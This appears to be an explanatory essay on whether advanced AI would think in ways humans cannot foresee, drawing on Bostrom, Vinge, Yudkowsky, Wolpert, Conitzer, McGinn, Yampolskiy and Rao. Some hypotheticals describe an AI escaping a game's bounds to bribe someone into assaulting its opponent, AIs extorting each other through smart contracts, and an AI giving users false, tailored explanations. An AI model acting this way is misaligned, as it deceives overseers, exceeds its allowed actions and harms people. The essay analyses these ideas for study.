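# Would Advanced AI Think in Ways Humans Cannot Anticipate, or Be More Mundane Than Expected?

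## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above that of any human. Much of the writing about it concerns when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Forecasters also disagree about what would make it superior. Some expect machines to have ideas that no human could foresee or even follow. Others expect machines to think in the ways people already do, but faster, with more memory, across more subjects and in far greater numbers.

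Two imaginary machines show the difference. The first does a century of ordinary research in a year. Human scientists would have reached its results eventually, and they can understand its papers, although it produces them faster than they can read them. The second produces a single theory of physics whose predictions keep coming true, but no physicist can follow it, even after a lifetime of explanation. Both machines would change the world a great deal. People would lack only the time to go through all of the first machine's research, and could still check any result they cared about, but more time would not help them understand the second machine's theory.

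In the forecasting literature, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes something close to the fast researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological development in less than ten. To illustrate the pace, they compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then comes in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. This example involves only ideas that humans had anyway. They argue that even ordinary ideas, at that speed, would arrive too fast for the people and institutions that have to make decisions about them, though they do not claim that machine ideas would in fact be ordinary.

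### Superintelligence and its three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018). This sets only a level of performance. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to extend human thinking, reproduces a passage in which Bostrom calls the definition noncommittal about how such a mind is implemented and whether it would have conscious experience. The same paper observes that people usually explain superintelligence as more of general human intelligence, though the definition does not require that. Machines of either imaginary kind could qualify, so long as their ability extended well beyond research.

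Bostrom then distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example, which Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Each of its thoughts could still be one that a person might have had. Such figures reflect the gap between brains and computer hardware. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's comparison, in which microprocessors run some ten million times faster than neurons, which peak at about 200 signals a second.

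A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. Corporations are a weak approximation. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no single employee could do, because the work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. But no corporation, however large, could write an operating system in one minute. Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group.

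A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. AISafety.info gives the example of Einstein, who invented general relativity when ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed. Less capable minds can still understand what a more capable one discovers. Average physicists learned the theory once Einstein had published it, and students still do.

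Bostrom also argues that the forms could lead to one another. Each is directly suited to different tasks, but a very fast mind, or a very large group of minds, could eventually design a qualitatively better one. So a forecaster who at first expects only faster or more numerous minds can still expect qualitatively better ones later.

More recent definitions set a higher bar by comparing the system with groups of people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define "artificial superintelligence" as a system that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The advantages they list for digital minds over brains include faster input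 and thought, larger working memory, perfect copying and the direct sharing of experience between copies. These are all advantages of speed, memory and number. But Genewein and colleagues add that such advantages might put AI systems under "quite alien" evolutionary pressures, so the list does not settle what the resulting minds would be like. They also insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any thinker.

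### What Vinge claimed

The expectation of a future that people cannot foresee owes much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. The article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his memory of meeting this problem himself when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "you can't write this story. Neither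 can anyone else."

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running fast, much like Bostrom's speed form. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, though he admitted he could not say precisely what. He argued by analogy that if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life would still not add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

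Even people who take Vinge seriously disagree about how much unpredictability follows from this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, split the view into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Those who speak of Vingean uncertainty accept the core claim but reject the strong one. They hold that we can't predict a smarter agent's moves, but we can predict that it will reach its goal.

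Vinge's paper also shifts between our failure to predict and our failure to understand. The wall across the future represents the limit of what we can predict. But Vinge closes the paper by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension, which concerns what we can understand.

### Three meanings of "cannot anticipate"

The phrase "ideas humans cannot anticipate" covers at least three situations, and much of the quarrel comes from moving between them without notice.

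An idea is *surprising in detail* when people did not predict it but recognise it as sound once they see it. Neat solutions to puzzles and clever legal arguments are examples.

An idea is *new but learnable* when people lack the concepts for it but can acquire them with time and teaching. MacAskill and Moorhouse's inventory of the past century gives many examples. Undergraduates now learn the theory of computation and the structure of DNA, but in 1925 nobody knew either, and no scientist then could have foreseen what others would later build on them.

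An idea is *beyond human understanding* when no unaided human could grasp it, however well someone explained it. Human ideas are beyond Vinge's dog in this way. Nobody can give a clear example of an idea that is beyond humans, because that would require understanding it, so arguments about this category rely heavily on analogy. The definition says "unaided" because people with paper, computers and colleagues can follow things they could not follow in their heads, and some of the disagreement is about whether there is a limit to what such aids can help people understand.

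Evidence that people cannot predict something in detail is not evidence that they cannot understand it. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes an idealised table: three identical round disks in a triangle, no friction, no slope, and a ball that loses no energy when it bounces. The rules are simple geometry, but nobody can predict where the ball will be after enough bounces, because each bounce off a curved surface magnifies the tiny error in the observer's knowledge of the ball's position. More intelligence does not solve this problem. Still, anyone who watches a recording of the game can explain every bounce.

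The same caution applies to machines. If an AI system makes a specific move that experts did not expect, the move may still rest on concepts they already have or could learn. Surprise also does not show that the system is better than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from a reference site on AI safety, notes that a machine might be unpredictable to humans because it searches a region of possibilities they handle badly, while being less competent overall.

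### A charge made against both sides

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand what another agent is doing, and when they lack human company. A machine that talks fluently and is hard to predict creates at least the first two conditions.

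One version of the charge of anthropomorphism is made against people who expect a machine to think like a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind, and that experts also slip into wording that assumes the very understanding in dispute. On this view, people who expect advanced AI to reason as humans do are wrongly inferring a human-like process from human-like output.

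People who expect AI to be an enlarged genius or a god are also accused of anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues observe that decades of fiction about near-human and superhuman machines reinforce the anthropomorphic habit. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether concern about the Singularity is just a narrative about fictional AI. Such critics can point to Vinge's talk of "benevolent gods". The writer Venkatesh Rao calls the error "hyperanthropomorphism", by which he means attributing enlarged versions of poorly defined human traits to AI.

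The opposite of anthropomorphism is also a mistake, which *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) calls anthropodenial, the tendency to see nonhumans as lacking human traits that they in fact have. Someone who insists that a system trained on human writing must be entirely alien may be making this mistake. Accusing someone of either mistake can at most explain how they came to hold a belief about machines, and whether that belief is true still depends on what the machines are like.

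### Four positions and three questions of fact

Four positions recur in the debate:

- Advanced AI would have ideas that humans cannot anticipate, because a more capable mind can find strategies that lie outside what people are able to imagine or search.
- The picture of unimaginable machine ideas is a human projection, and little remains of it once its holders have to say which abilities they mean.
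- Humans can understand anything a machine can, given time and tools; this is the universality thesis.
- AI will be superhuman but uneven, far ahead of people in some tasks and behind in others, and its strength will come from familiar abilities in unfamiliar amounts.

These four positions can overlap. Someone who believes in universality can also expect machines to have uneven abilities, and can accept that their moves will surprise everyone. Some of the disagreement is about words or about what counts as an explanation, but it also involves three questions of fact.

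One question is whether results beyond human reach need new concepts. When a machine solves a mathematical problem that people could not, its proof may rest on a concept nobody had, or the machine may have combined known methods by searching longer and more widely than any mathematician could. The length of the proof is a poor guide to which of these happened, because a proof of ten million easy steps would be too long for anyone to read but could contain no new ideas.

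Go and chess come close to testing whether people can learn from a stronger machine, because programs play both better than any human and people can study their games. If players absorb ideas from the programs' play and improve, those ideas were new but learnable. If players fail to learn, the result is harder to interpret, because poor teaching or lack of time can also cause failure.

One question is whether AI systems represent the world as people do or use alien concepts, meaning concepts that causally affect a system's processing but that humans cannot comprehend. Genewein and colleagues report an argument from the researcher Neil Lawrence for taking the possibility of alien concepts seriously. He argues that humans can think far more than they can say, so they must compress what they know into abstractions that they can plan with and pass on. A machine that can receive and send information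 at enormous rates may not need to do this, and may form different abstractions or none. However, Genewein and colleagues note that training on human data seems, at least to some degree, to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, though they think it is unclear whether that is enough.

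## The case that advanced AI would have ideas humans cannot anticipate

The arguments that machines would have ideas no human could anticipate support conclusions of very different strength. Reasoning about chess programs supports the modest claim that a stronger player's moves will surprise a weaker one. Arguments from evolution are meant to show something stronger, that human minds lack some abilities altogether. The boldest arguments, which use an analogy with ants and philosophical reasoning about the limits of minds, concern ideas that people could not understand even after a patient explanation.

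### Predicting the result without the moves

Arbital's *Deep Blue* dates the first superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. The match is an example of Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers could not have known its moves in advance, because anyone who could predict them exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But the programmers knew the program would steer towards winning positions, so they could predict the result of a game better than any single move in it.

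Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will arrive. People usually predict a process by picturing its present state and working forward step by step, as astronomers do with the planets. The passenger can't do this. He can predict the arrival without even knowing where the drive began, because he knows that his friend wants to get to the airport, plans competently and knows the city.

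One reader objected, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that coin tosses have the same property. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but over many tosses about half will be heads, and coins are not intelligent. The discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong includes a reply to a similar objection about pinball machines. You can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from the probabilities for each bounce, but you can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities you would give to each of his moves.

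Yudkowsky's comparison in *Vingean uncertainty* shows why. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue is an imaginary opponent that picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so it makes a move you gave a 30% chance 30% of the time. You assign the same probabilities to both opponents' moves at every turn, but you expect to do far better against RandomBlue. In the extreme case, a beginner gives each of twenty legal moves a 5% chance. RandomBlue then moves entirely at random and loses to almost anyone, while Deep Blue is as strong as ever. An observer with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play, so its beliefs about the moves would always be consistent with its beliefs about the result. Human observers can't do that, so they have to account for Deep Blue's strength separately from their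 predictions of its moves.

A surprising move by Deep Blue also means something different from one by RandomBlue. Suppose you think move A would give your opponent a 60% chance of winning and move Z only 30%. Against Deep Blue, you expect A and think Z very unlikely, but it plays Z. Deep Blue plays whichever move its search rates highest, so it must have rated Z above A and every other move. You might have overrated A, but that would explain the choice only if you had also overrated every other move that looked better than Z. More likely, Z is better than you thought, and you should now expect to do worse in the game. If RandomBlue plays Z, you learn nothing about how good Z is, because RandomBlue chose it at random. You still think Z is a poor move, so you should expect to win sooner.

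This inference depends on knowing beforehand that the opponent is strong. A surprising move is not evidence of competence by itself, so people who see an unfamiliar AI system do something odd need a track record, or some other reason to trust the system, before they conclude that the move was good.

The forecaster also has to know the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it because they had written it into the program. Predicting that a system will reach its goal is much less informative when people are unsure what the goal is. *Vingean uncertainty* offers the partial answer that people can sometimes recognise good design without knowing its purpose. Someone who found a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables could guess that a capable designer had put them there to carry electricity efficiently, without any idea what the electricity was for.

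Even when the goal is known and the player is proven, the argument shows only that ideas will be surprising in detail. Deep Blue's opponents knew the rules and could see every legal move. They failed to pick out the best one, but that is very different from being unable to understand it.

### Strategies that depend on unknown facts

An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer who can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. How much this can happen depends on the setting. It can't happen in tic-tac-toe, because people already know how to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, and the same would hold in any game simple enough for people to have worked out completely.

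Arbital also warns that every game takes place somewhere in the real world. A machine playing tic-tac-toe that could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. Its options would then extend beyond the moves in the game. The example is a joke, but it makes the serious point that anyone whose safety argument assumes a closed setting has to show that the setting really is closed.

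In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is a person living about a thousand years ago who wants to cool a house. They could think of running cold river water through it, or of building somewhere cooler. But they would have no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even if they saw an accurate drawing of one. It relies on the relation between the pressure and temperature of a gas, and on electricity to drive a compressor. They know about neither, and thinking faster about the drawing would not supply the missing facts.

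This example also suggests that strong uncontainability is more plausible for a rich subject that people understand poorly, such as human psychology, than for one whose laws they have tested thoroughly. Chemists, for instance, have good reason to think that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing them. One reply is that people in every earlier century were missing important facts, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first to have them all.

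However, the air conditioner was a new idea that a medieval householder could have learned from a patient teacher, having the same kind of brain as the engineers who later built it. The claim that people could no more understand advanced AI's ideas than a chimpanzee could understand an air conditioner needs a further argument, either that machine minds will be very different from ours or that our own minds have fixed limits.

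Yudkowsky argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, also on Read the Sequences, that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species have to share most of their design. The dot is surrounded by minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, then the minds these might grow into, and then everything else. He says two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He supports this by counting the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. Any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

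The range of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI must think as we do. It is weak evidence about which minds people will actually build, since developers do not pick designs at random, and a system trained on human writing may end up much closer to human minds than a typical possible mind would be. Yudkowsky's warning against generalising about minds also applies to the claim that every superintelligence would have ideas beyond human understanding, because that claim covers an enormous range of minds too, and any of them could be an exception.

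### What evolution suggests about human limits

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that human minds have fixed limits. He asks whether there are things we cannot even conceive of. These would differ from facts we can conceive of but will never know, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur.

Wolpert starts from the rarity of high abstract intelligence. Vision, immune defence and the ability to follow one voice in a noisy crowd all need complicated machinery, yet they are common among animals. Wolpert thinks the simplest explanation is that abstract intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good, since the brain uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ. Humans would therefore have evolved only as much intelligence as they needed to survive as foragers in Africa. If a complete science requires a mental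 ability that neither helped foragers nor came as a side effect of one that did, then humans do not have that ability and their science will never be complete.

The argument is valid, but nobody knows whether there is any such ability. It also seems to imply that people should lack particle physics, which did nothing for foragers either. Wolpert raises this difficulty himself and tentatively answers that people used their first abilities to make tools for thinking, such as language and writing, and that these helped them make better technology, which in turn gave them better tools for thinking. He suspects that this process enlarged the abilities humans started with but added no new kinds. For example, we can hold only about seven items in working memory, and a notebook gets around that limit without changing how we reason. Defenders of the universality thesis think this enlargement is enough.

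Wolpert next argues that the range of cognitive abilities found across all species, including sensing, remembering and planning, has grown over the history of life, setting aside mass extinctions. If the trend continues, he claims, some future organisms will have kinds of cognition that no present species has. He adds that big jumps have often come when separate units combined into a larger one, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms.

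I would accept most of this as a guess about the future of cognition, but it does not show that any ideas would be beyond human understanding. Wolpert does not define a "kind" of ability, so it is hard to say how fast the collection has grown. A species can also lack an ability and still learn what it reveals. People can't navigate by echo as bats do, but they worked out how echolocation functions and built sonar.

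Wolpert's boldest statistical argument compares humans with other species. We can confidently say that no other species that has ever lived could fully understand physical reality, because parts of our own science are beyond them. Humans are the only species we can't judge this way. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next case will match the earlier ones when those all agree. The rule initially treats every underlying rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A rate p produces n matches in a row with probability p^n. Averaging p with those probabilities as weights means dividing the integral of p^(n+1), which is 1/(n+2), by the integral of p^n, which is 1/(n+1), to get (n+1)/(n+2).

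After one matching case, the probability that the next will match is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. After n matching cases, the probability that the next will be an exception is 1/(n+2). Wolpert speaks of billions of species. With one billion matching cases, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

Before humans had any science, this reasoning would have wrongly predicted that they would almost certainly never develop it. None of the other billion species had done so, and Laplace's rule would therefore have given humans a chance of about one in a billion. The rule works only if the next case resembles the earlier ones in the relevant way, and humans differ from other species in the very ability at issue. Wolpert himself argues that no other species has a science to match ours, and points to how thoroughly humans have transformed the planet. If we count only other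 species that have science, n is zero and the rule gives 1/2, which is the answer it gives when there is no evidence.

Wolpert calls the argument crude, and its failure does not show that human understanding is complete, because a species can have some science and still fail to understand a great deal.

Wolpert also sees signs of a limit on human thought in the way human mathematics is written. Every proof is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkably lucky if a tool that people developed for talking to each other could also express everything about reality. An ant that described the world in terms of scent trails might also believe that they could express everything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't form the idea of a question, and Wolpert asks whether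 there are ideas just as basic that we can't form.

This argument is hard to apply to AI because digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols. If part of reality can't be described in that form, an AI running on a digital computer would face the same barrier as a mathematician. It might get much further within the barrier, but that would be a different kind of advantage from getting past it. Wolpert mentions the possibility of computers more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but nobody has built a more powerful one.

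Wolpert's separate argument about AI concerns groups of systems. He expects AIs to make agreements through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a deal automatically. In one of his examples, a third AI reads a contract between two others before it takes effect. The third AI demands money from one of them and threatens to pay that same AI later if it refuses. The threat could change how both parties to the contract behave, because the size of the payment would depend on what the recipient did under the contract, and the other party would know this. Smart contracts can run any program, and no general method can determine what every program will do. Wolpert concludes that the behaviour of such networks will soon be beyond what humans can work out even in theory, and that the singularity will come from many interacting systems. He compares this with the flash crash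 of 2010, when simple trading programs wiped about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

The extortion scheme is surprising, but a reader can follow it once someone explains it. The mathematical result is too weak to support his conclusion. It rules out a single method for predicting every program, but people can still easily predict many particular programs. It also limits AIs as much as humans and, like the ideal pinball table, concerns prediction rather than understanding.

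Wolpert suggests ways to investigate whether there are things we can't conceive of. People might extend their brains with new devices, learn to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials, or create more capable successors, whether biological or artificial. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years and proposes asking them whether such things exist. If they said yes, we would have trouble checking the answer because we could not understand an example. We could still test whether predictions based on the supposed idea came true. If they did, that would show that the successors knew something we did not, but not whether we could learn it.

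### Humans in the service of ants

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, considers what it would be like to live alongside a machine that had ideas beyond human understanding. Conitzer accepts that he can't give a direct example, since any option he wrote down would be one that a human had thought of. He instead puts ants in the place of humans and humans in the place of the AI. He imagines that the ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would conceive of it. He tells the story through invented memoirs by these humans.

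In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they have built anteater farms that cover a significant fraction of the land. They release each anteater right beside a colony and spear it at once. Sometimes the anteater eats a lot of ants first, which makes the humans sad, but on average this arrangement gives them the most satisfaction. The ants would hate it if they understood it, but they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

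Many stories about AI going wrong have the same structure as the one about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Conitzer argues that readers of that story can see the disaster coming. The ants, by contrast, could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards.

In another memoir, a fungus is killing the ants. These humans are free to study the world, and they soon identify the fungus. But to prevent anything like the anteater farms, they may take only actions that the ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal because that is too far from anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer also considers humans who may only give the ants information. These humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease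 to them.

Together the two memoirs describe a dilemma. If the ants let the humans do things that ants can't understand, they may get anteater farms. If the ants refuse, they lose the antifungal. Conitzer thinks people would face the same choice with an AI that was as far above them as they are above ants.

He admits that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved while AI is built by us. The more important objection is that ants have no language and no science. Humans, unlike ants, can ask what is killing them, look at a spore through a microscope, spend years learning biology from someone who knows it, and pass on what they learn. The gap between us and a superintelligence might therefore be large but different in kind from the gap between ants and us.

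Conitzer replies that this removes the problem only if humans can, in principle, learn everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near our limit, because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. He also concedes that the ant comparison would not apply to the milder kinds of AI that many researchers may have in mind.

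The memoirs are best read as describing what would follow from a very large gap, and they give no evidence that the gap will exist. But part of the dilemma would remain even if humans could learn everything. If the ants could understand antifungals after ten years of lessons, but the fungus would destroy them within a month, they would still have to choose between trusting the humans and going without the treatment. A machine with new but learnable ideas could put people in that position whenever a decision was urgent.

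### Closed minds and complete explanations

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, for example, but electrons still exist. McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds, unlike those of other animals, can grasp everything.

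McGinn also argues that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, so it could never form the concept of an atom or arrive at the correct physics. It might still notice that the behaviour of solid objects needed explaining, and remain permanently puzzled. McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that neither looking inward nor studying the brain will give us the concept of that property. He concedes that our long failure to solve the problem only suggests this, since a solution might still turn up.

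Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People can understand part of the world, by having an accurate theory of it, or understand a theory, by finding that it makes intuitive sense. McGinn concludes that we can never have the true theory of consciousness because every account of it leaves us baffled. This doesn't follow, because our bafflement shows only that the accounts are unintuitive. In quantum mechanics, for example, the idea that a particle can be in two places at once may never feel natural to anyone, but physicists can write down the equations and use them to describe what particles do.

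This also weakens Conitzer's use of quantum physics as evidence of a limit. Quantum physics may well show a limit on intuition, but people still discovered the theory and can teach it. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds are open to everything. In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Edis go further and put the burden of proof on those who believe in permanent mysteries. People can combine tools for thinking in endless ways, so anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery would have to show that no combination could bring us closer to solving it. That standard is very demanding, and failing to meet it would not prove that a solution was within reach.

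Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no human could completely understand any explanation that was 100% accurate. His simplest example is a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation of a refusal that named only the two most important facts would not be fully accurate, because the other 98 also contributed. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate, but it would amount to a copy of the model, and nobody would learn much from reading it.

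He supports the claim with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three bits and only four strings of two bits, so no method can shorten every three-bit string without giving two of them the same code. The same holds at any length. If an explanation must be shorter than the full record of a decision and still keep all the relevant information, some decisions have no explanation.

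This argument depends mostly on its demand for complete accuracy. A doctor who explains a diagnosis leaves out nearly everything that happened in their brain, but we don't normally call the diagnosis incomprehensible. Yampolskiy accepts that people are also black boxes in this sense, so the result isn't specific to superintelligence. It already applies to the mortgage network, which has no ideas that a bank clerk would find strange. The compression result shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that an AI's useful decisions are among them. He also draws on Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements can't be proved within a given system, but that limit applies to any reasoner using the system, including an AI.

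Yampolskiy's comparison with teaching is more persuasive. Adults who tell a small child where babies come from have to simplify, and some make up a story about a stork. The child can't tell whether the answer is simplified or made up. An AI far more capable than its users could also give them a simplified or false explanation, tailored to what they were likely to believe. People would need a way to check the explanation without understanding all of it.

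He grants that people could in theory follow any of these explanations given infinite time, but says that in practice their memory and attention would give out long before they finished. On this view, people might be able to learn every idea in the explanations, which would still be too long for anyone to finish.

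## The case that unimaginable machine ideas are a human projection

Conitzer uses ants and McGinn uses monkeys to ask readers to imagine a mind as far above them as they are above an animal. Some critics reply that nobody can do this, and that people who try only imagine an enlarged human being. On this view, people exaggerate what they admire in a genius, such as foresight, originality and cunning, and call the result alien. If the critics are right, the imagined mind reflects the people who imagined it and gives no evidence about machines.

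People habitually attribute human traits to machines. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. They searched hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were becoming more common in work on language models. The researcher Eric Drexler accuses AI safety research of assuming that any sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. AI systems, unlike animals, do not descend from creatures that each had to struggle to keep a single body alive.

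*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of projection from old pulp magazines. Their covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. An insect-like alien would have no reason to find a woman attractive, but the illustrators found women attractive, so the scene probably never struck them as odd.

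### Rao's two conditions

The fullest version of this argument is Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. Rao accepts that AI has ordinary dangers, such as armed drones that can kill people and trading programs that can lose billions. He rejects the belief that AI is dangerous in a special way because it will have "super" versions of human sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He calls these pseudo-traits because he thinks the words refer vaguely to something real but are too poorly defined to reason with. He compares them to the dragons on old sea maps. A sailor who packed an enchanted spear for dragons might find the spear useful against a shark, but the enchantment wouldn't help.

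Rao sets two conditions for a claim about a "super" mind to be meaningful. First, there must be something it is like to be the system, which means it has experiences from its own point of view, as a bat presumably does and a stone does not. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who applied it to bats. Second, the system's experience must involve "an enhanced entanglement with reality relative to our own" in at least one respect. Rao complains that nearly everyone argues about the enhancement and skips the question of whether there is any experience to enhance.

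He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a computer could have experiences. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with circuits that do the same work, until the whole brain is silicon. He can't say whether the resulting robot would feel anything, but he accepts that the question makes sense. He picks a salamander because it is not very clever, which shows that having experiences has little to do with intelligence.

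Rao then describes how he thinks people arrive at the idea of superintelligence. They start with one measurable part of intelligence, such as how many moves ahead a player can see. They extend the trend and treat the number as if it were intelligence, so that seeing twice as far ahead means being twice as intelligent. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, grow along with it. Then they credit the imaginary result with a point of view, name it "superintelligence", and reason about how it would behave.

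Rao's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Counting moves ahead makes sense in Go, where the rules describe everything that can happen. Rao denies that we can infer anything about a general trait from progress on that measure. He compares the inference to arguing that, because matter ranges from solid rock to thin vapour, there must be something thinner still that ghosts are made of.

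### The bus timetable

Rao gives the example of a printed bus timetable. He says it "thinks 1000 moves ahead" before the pattern repeats, and that anyone who can't memorise it would have to call it smarter than they are.

The example does show that the number of moves ahead proves nothing by itself, but the timetable and a game-playing program look ahead in different senses. The LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* includes the reply that if roadworks divert the buses next Monday, the timetable will be wrong and can't correct itself. A chess program works out a new plan after any legal reply, including one that nobody has ever played. If each side always has thirty legal moves, the next four moves could go 30^4, or 810,000, ways, and the program has to handle the ones that matter. The timetable lists a single sequence of a thousand events that a person worked out beforehand.

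The timetable is a good answer to people who infer general intelligence from one impressive number, but a poor answer to people who point to a program's victories, because a program must cope with whatever strong opponents do in order to beat them. Rao is still right that victories at Go are evidence of skill at Go, so anyone who expects the same superiority in physics or politics needs a further reason.

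### Defining ability by results

Rao's requirement that a system have experiences is harder to defend. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and nobody had to establish whether it had experiences to know that it had won. Natural selection has no experiences either, yet it regularly produces viruses that resist existing medicines. If a system can win at chess without experiences, Rao needs to explain why it would need them to win at business or war.

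In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the pseudo-traits by defining intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all of them turn another form of energy into motion.

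Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and such forecasts come true 80% of the time. If her score is the probability she gave to what happened, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Claiming to be certain of rain averages 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and claiming 99% averages about −0.93, which is worse. In general, when the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Logarithmic scores also add, so the total is the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two.

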